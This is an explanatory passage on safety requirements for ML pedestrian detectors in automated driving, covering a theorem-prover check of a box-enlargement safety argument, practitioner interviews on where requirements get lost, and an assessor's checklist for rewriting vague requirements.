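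The template helps a team find missing requirements more than it helps them decide when they have done enough. It sets no value for an "improbable" fault, and it leaves experts to judge whether the network's internal concepts are sensible. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues also postponed dealing with redundancy. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) still found no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument for automated driving.

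### Checking an argument with a theorem prover

A safety argument can look complete but still have a missing step. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) examines such a gap for a detector whose boxes do not always cover the whole pedestrian. The paper defines a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the labelled one, assuming that the planner never enters the predicted box.

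The usual overlap score, IoU, can wrongly rank a predicted box that misses part of a pedestrian above one that covers the whole person. If the true box is 40 × 100 pixels, a 32 × 100 box inside it has an IoU of 0.8, while a 60 × 120 box around it has an IoU of only 0.56.

Their remedy is to enlarge every predicted box. In the example, the worst box in the training data had to become 1.9 times as wide to cover its label, and another had to become 1.2 times as high. The software therefore enlarges all boxes by these factors. The argument at first had two premises:

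1. The training data are a faithful approximation of the operational design domain.
2. In the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.

The conclusion was that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians everywhere in the operational design domain. Cheng and colleagues translated all three statements into formulas for a theorem prover. They interpreted the first premise very generously, taking it to mean that whatever holds for all training images also holds on the road. The conclusion still did not follow, because the second premise is about labels rather than the pedestrians themselves. To prove it, they had to add two premises: that every label contains the whole pedestrian, and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

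The added premise about labels is a data requirement that someone has to verify, like the one in the crossing study above. Without the proof attempt, a team could easily have left this verification unassigned.

The gap also affects numerical confidence. If both original premises had 100% confidence, a common method for combining evidence would give the conclusion 100% as well, even though it did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined figure as an upper bound at most.

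The proof is valid, but its premises can still be false. No real data set satisfies the first premise in its generous form. The second fails if the detector completely misses even one labelled pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge. Wider boxes could also make the car brake for people on the pavement. The exercise is useful for the list of premises it produces, which a team can obtain on paper by asking at each step what else must be true.

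### Where requirements get lost in practice

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Seventeen of them discussed breaking requirements down. Several could derive a rough accuracy requirement for the perception system from a vehicle function, but found it harder to derive requirements for the data and labels. One said that developers have to translate the accuracy again to work out how precise the labels must be, and that things easily get lost in that step.

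Two interviewees had received precise requirements that were impossible to meet with the data the client supplied. Seven raised traceability as an issue. When a vehicle-level measure misses its target, engineers struggle to find the responsible module, because modules that work alone may fail in combination. Habibullah and colleagues also report that trace links need to include models and data sets as well as code.

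*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) used the same interviews to study data. It reported a lack of common measures for data variation, opaque data selection and inconsistent manual labels. At a validation workshop, data selection received the most votes among the data topics, but only six of 46 (13%). All the companies were active in Sweden. The interviews identify places where requirements break down, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens across the industry.

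Interviewees made similar complaints in the ten interviews on monitors. One engineer did not understand a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions".

### An assessor's checklist

A vague requirement such as "The detector shall reliably detect pedestrians in varying weather" often passes review because everyone agrees with it. An assessor can check each requirement for eight items and ask for a rewrite wherever one is missing.

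| Item | Weak version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Trace to a hazard | None | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian; at most 10⁻⁷ such collisions per hour |
| Context | "Varying weather" | Urban roads in daylight, up to 60 km/h, dry or light rain |
| Measurable limit | "Reliably" | Fewer than 1% of pedestrians entering the car's path remain undetected when the car must start braking |
| Confidence level | None | 95% |
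| Data source | None | At most 2 misses in 628 independent encounters, recorded with the production camera on streets absent from training |
| Assumptions | None | The radar catches at least 99% of the camera's misses; pedestrians enter the path at most once in 1,000 hours |
| Owner | None | The head of camera perception; the radar team owns the 99% |
| Reaction to a violation | None | In heavier rain, the car tells the driver that pedestrian braking is unavailable; if field data show 1% or more missed, the owner restricts the function |

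Schwalbe asks similar questions about any performance claim, including whether the metric is correct, the result is statistically significant and the test data are representative. Who owns a limit and what happens when it is violated matter just as much, because a limit won't protect anyone if nobody has to act on it.

The rewritten version may still be wrong, but a reviewer can dispute the 60 km/h figure or ask how the team knows that pedestrians enter the path only once in 1,000 hours. A reviewer could hardly dispute "reliably" because it is so vague. The rewrite also excludes heavy rain, so another requirement must ensure that the car recognises heavy rain.

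Requirements that are sound individually can still fail as a set. Every assumption in one requirement should appear as a requirement on another component or as something to monitor on the road. In the example, a radar specified to catch only 95% of the camera's misses would permit five times the accepted risk. The individual risk limits must also add up to no more than the total. If the manufacturer accepts 10⁻⁷ pedestrian collisions per hour from all causes and five teams each work to a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸, the vehicle can exceed its limit by 50% even if every team meets its own.

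The reviewer should repeat these checks when a component changes. If developers retrain the camera network, it may miss different pedestrians, so the team has to measure the radar's 99% figure again even though the radar has not changed.
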